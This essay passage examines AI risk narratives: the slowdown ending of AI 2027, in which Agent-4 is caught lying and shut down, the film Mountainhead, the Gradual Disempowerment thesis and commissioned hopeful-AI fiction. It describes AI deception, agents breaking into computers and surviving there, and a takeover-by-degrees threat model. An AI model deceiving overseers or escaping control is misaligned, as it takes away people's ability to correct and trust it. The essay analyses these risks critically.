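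In the second ending, the committee slows down. Outside researchers help catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. To stay ahead of China in the meantime, the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. By 2028 the committee has a superintelligence that does as it is told. The AIs of both countries make a deal, poverty and most diseases disappear, and people live comfortably on a basic income.

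This is the happy ending, but a small committee now controls the most powerful system on Earth. Its members could decide what everyone else earns, and nobody outside the committee could stop them. The story doesn't present them as tyrants, so it isn't a control story in the usual sense, but it shows how measures to prevent a takeover, such as merging the leading projects, can concentrate power. Hardly any earlier story shows this so clearly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues warn that they don't endorse many of the choices in this ending.

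In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government might ever slow AI down, Vance worried that if only the United States paused, Americans could end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. The scenario warns of machine takeover, but Vance's answer was about people using AI to control other people. The interview doesn't show that the scenario changed any White House policy.

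AI 2027 has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred, though it has been less wrong than many critics expected. When Kokotajlo's group graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. In late 2025 the group pushed its expected dates several years later, and in spring 2026 it reversed part of that change. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely than 2027 when the scenario came out. In the story, AI agents first become able to break into other computers and survive there on their own in early 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although they were not trying to escape.

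Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem to be based on scientific evidence. A blogger known as titotal examined the calculations behind the dates and found that one of the curves would shoot up within a few years almost regardless of the starting figures. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued that people in a world with such advanced medicine would also have much better defences against disease, yet in the story only the attacker benefits.

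Telling events as a story also makes them seem more likely than they are. Suppose a plot needs 20 independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all of them happen is only about 12% (0.9^20), yet each added detail makes the story easier to believe. A second ending helps a little, because it reminds readers that events could go another way.

### The owners in *Mountainhead*

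*AI 2027* says little about what the people on the committee are like. Jesse Armstrong's film *Mountainhead* (2025) is almost entirely about such people. Four rich friends spend a weekend at a mountain house. One, Venis, owns a social network with billions of users and has just released tools that let anyone make perfect fake videos. People around the world are killing one another because of the videos. Another guest, Jeff, owns an AI that can recognise the fakes but hesitates to sell it.

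The others follow the massacres on their phones and wonder whether they should take over a few countries. When Jeff seems ready to act against Venis, they decide to kill Jeff, justifying it with philosophy and talk about the future of the species. They try ineptly and fail, and by the next morning Jeff and Venis are doing business again.

Unlike O'Brien in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the four friends have no plan. Venis did not intend the killings, but he chooses not to stop them because he doesn't want to look weak. The film explains, as Orwell does not, how people could gain power over a world they have hardly thought about and do terrible harm through vanity and competition with their friends.

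Some reviewers found the men too alike and too unpleasant to spend a whole film with. More seriously, the camera stays in the house, so viewers learn a great deal about how the owners talk but very little about how the software works or what it is like to live under it. Viewers see the victims only as pictures on a phone, much as Venis does. The film also makes the danger look like a matter of character, but a kinder owner with the same network would still have far too much power.

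### Why gradual disempowerment resists a plot

In all three stories, someone or something wants power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires neither a rebel machine nor a ruling group. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people.

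A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns wages herself. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. Governments need taxpayers as well as officials and soldiers. Culture also depends on people, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them.

AI could end this dependence in stages:

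1. Companies hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster. Those that insist on human approval for everything fall behind.
2. People earn less from work, so what they want to buy has less influence on what the economy produces.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers. They have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, rather like states that live on oil money.
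4. AI produces more of the news and entertainment, and becomes many people's adviser or friend. People then learn about the changes largely through AI.
5. Companies use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

The obvious remedies may not solve the problem. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, the customer can still buy her coffee, but she now depends on a state that no longer needs her. Solving misalignment in individual AI systems would not be enough either, because this could happen even if each system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think people might end up comfortable but without influence, which is close to what Samuel Butler imagined in 1863. In a worse version, machines outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The researchers add that nobody has a concrete,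 plausible plan to prevent this.

The argument depends on AI replacing people in almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. Another difficulty is that somebody would presumably still own the companies, and if the owners stayed in charge, the result would be a control story. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners would stay in charge, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

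*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes and no single event defines. Most plots need such an agent and such an event. A hero cannot stop this kind of loss by switching off a machine, and a manager who refuses to use AI loses customers. Many of the steps toward it look like good news, such as cheaper goods, less crime and a patient adviser for everyone. One Percent Rule's *The Skynet Fallacy* argues that cinema has not taught audiences how to feel about power "that lacks a center".

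Pixar's *WALL·E* (2008) shows how hard it is to depict AI danger without a villain. Its humans have lived on a spaceship for centuries, and machines serve them so well that they can hardly walk. But this decline takes place before the film begins, and the plot depends on an autopilot that follows a secret order and fights the captain for the wheel. E. M. Forster had the same difficulty in "The Machine Stops", and ended the story with the machine breaking down.

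A long television series might do better. *The Wire* (2002–2008) follows the police, schools and a newspaper in Baltimore, where people who chase good statistics or prizes do a lot of damage without anyone directing it. A similar series could cover thirty years in the lives of one family and the firm that employs them, with each sensible decision leaving them less to decide. The audience would have to notice the loss before the characters do.

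### Hopeful stories on commission

The Future of Life Institute has paid for hopeful stories as well as frightening ones. In 2022 it held a worldbuilding contest with prizes worth up to $100,000. Entrants described the year 2045 through a timeline, short stories about a day in someone's life, and a piece of art, music or other media. The rules specified that AI with the full range of human abilities had existed for at least five years, that the world had avoided major wars, and that it was not a dystopia. Entrants had to explain how people had kept AI safe and whether one system was much more powerful than the rest. The institute later made a podcast about some of the winning worlds.

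These questions cover both dangers and the institutions that Noessel found missing from films. Another project paired AI researchers with filmmakers, and each pair turned a research paper into a scene. The scene had to include AI but could not be about AI as a threat or about whether an AI is a person. This rule forces writers away from familiar plots, but it also excludes much that the public should think about.

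There is little evidence that such projects change people's minds. Watching *Robot and Frank*, for example, hardly changed whether students would use a care robot. No published experiment seems to have tested the contest's stories on readers. So far, stories about well-behaved AI have had a better-documented effect on language models than on people.

Television has probably changed behaviour in other fields. From 1988, a Harvard project persuaded American television writers to mention designated drivers, who stay sober to take their friends home. More than 160 programmes did so within a few years, and polls found that more people were using designated drivers, though advertising and stricter laws may have contributed. Viewers also only had to choose a driver, whereas a story about governing AI well in 2045 gives them no equally obvious next step.

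Some people object that fiction made to persuade is advocacy. The contest's rules required stories to assume that human-level AI would arrive and that things would go well, so the stories can't be evidence for either. A sponsor's views can also change. In 2025 the institute offered another $100,000 in prizes for creative work based on *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, that argues against building such AI at all. Noessel had said he did not want to turn science fiction into propaganda, and he would probably think a contest tied to one essay comes too close to that.

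A story written for a political purpose can still have value. Orwell wrote in 1946 that every line of serious work he had written for ten years was directly or indirectly against totalitarianism, and three years later he published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He chose his own subject and was free to let the Party win. Writers entering a contest for hopeful stories can't use that kind of ending, however likely it seems, so readers should know who set the rules and paid for the prize.
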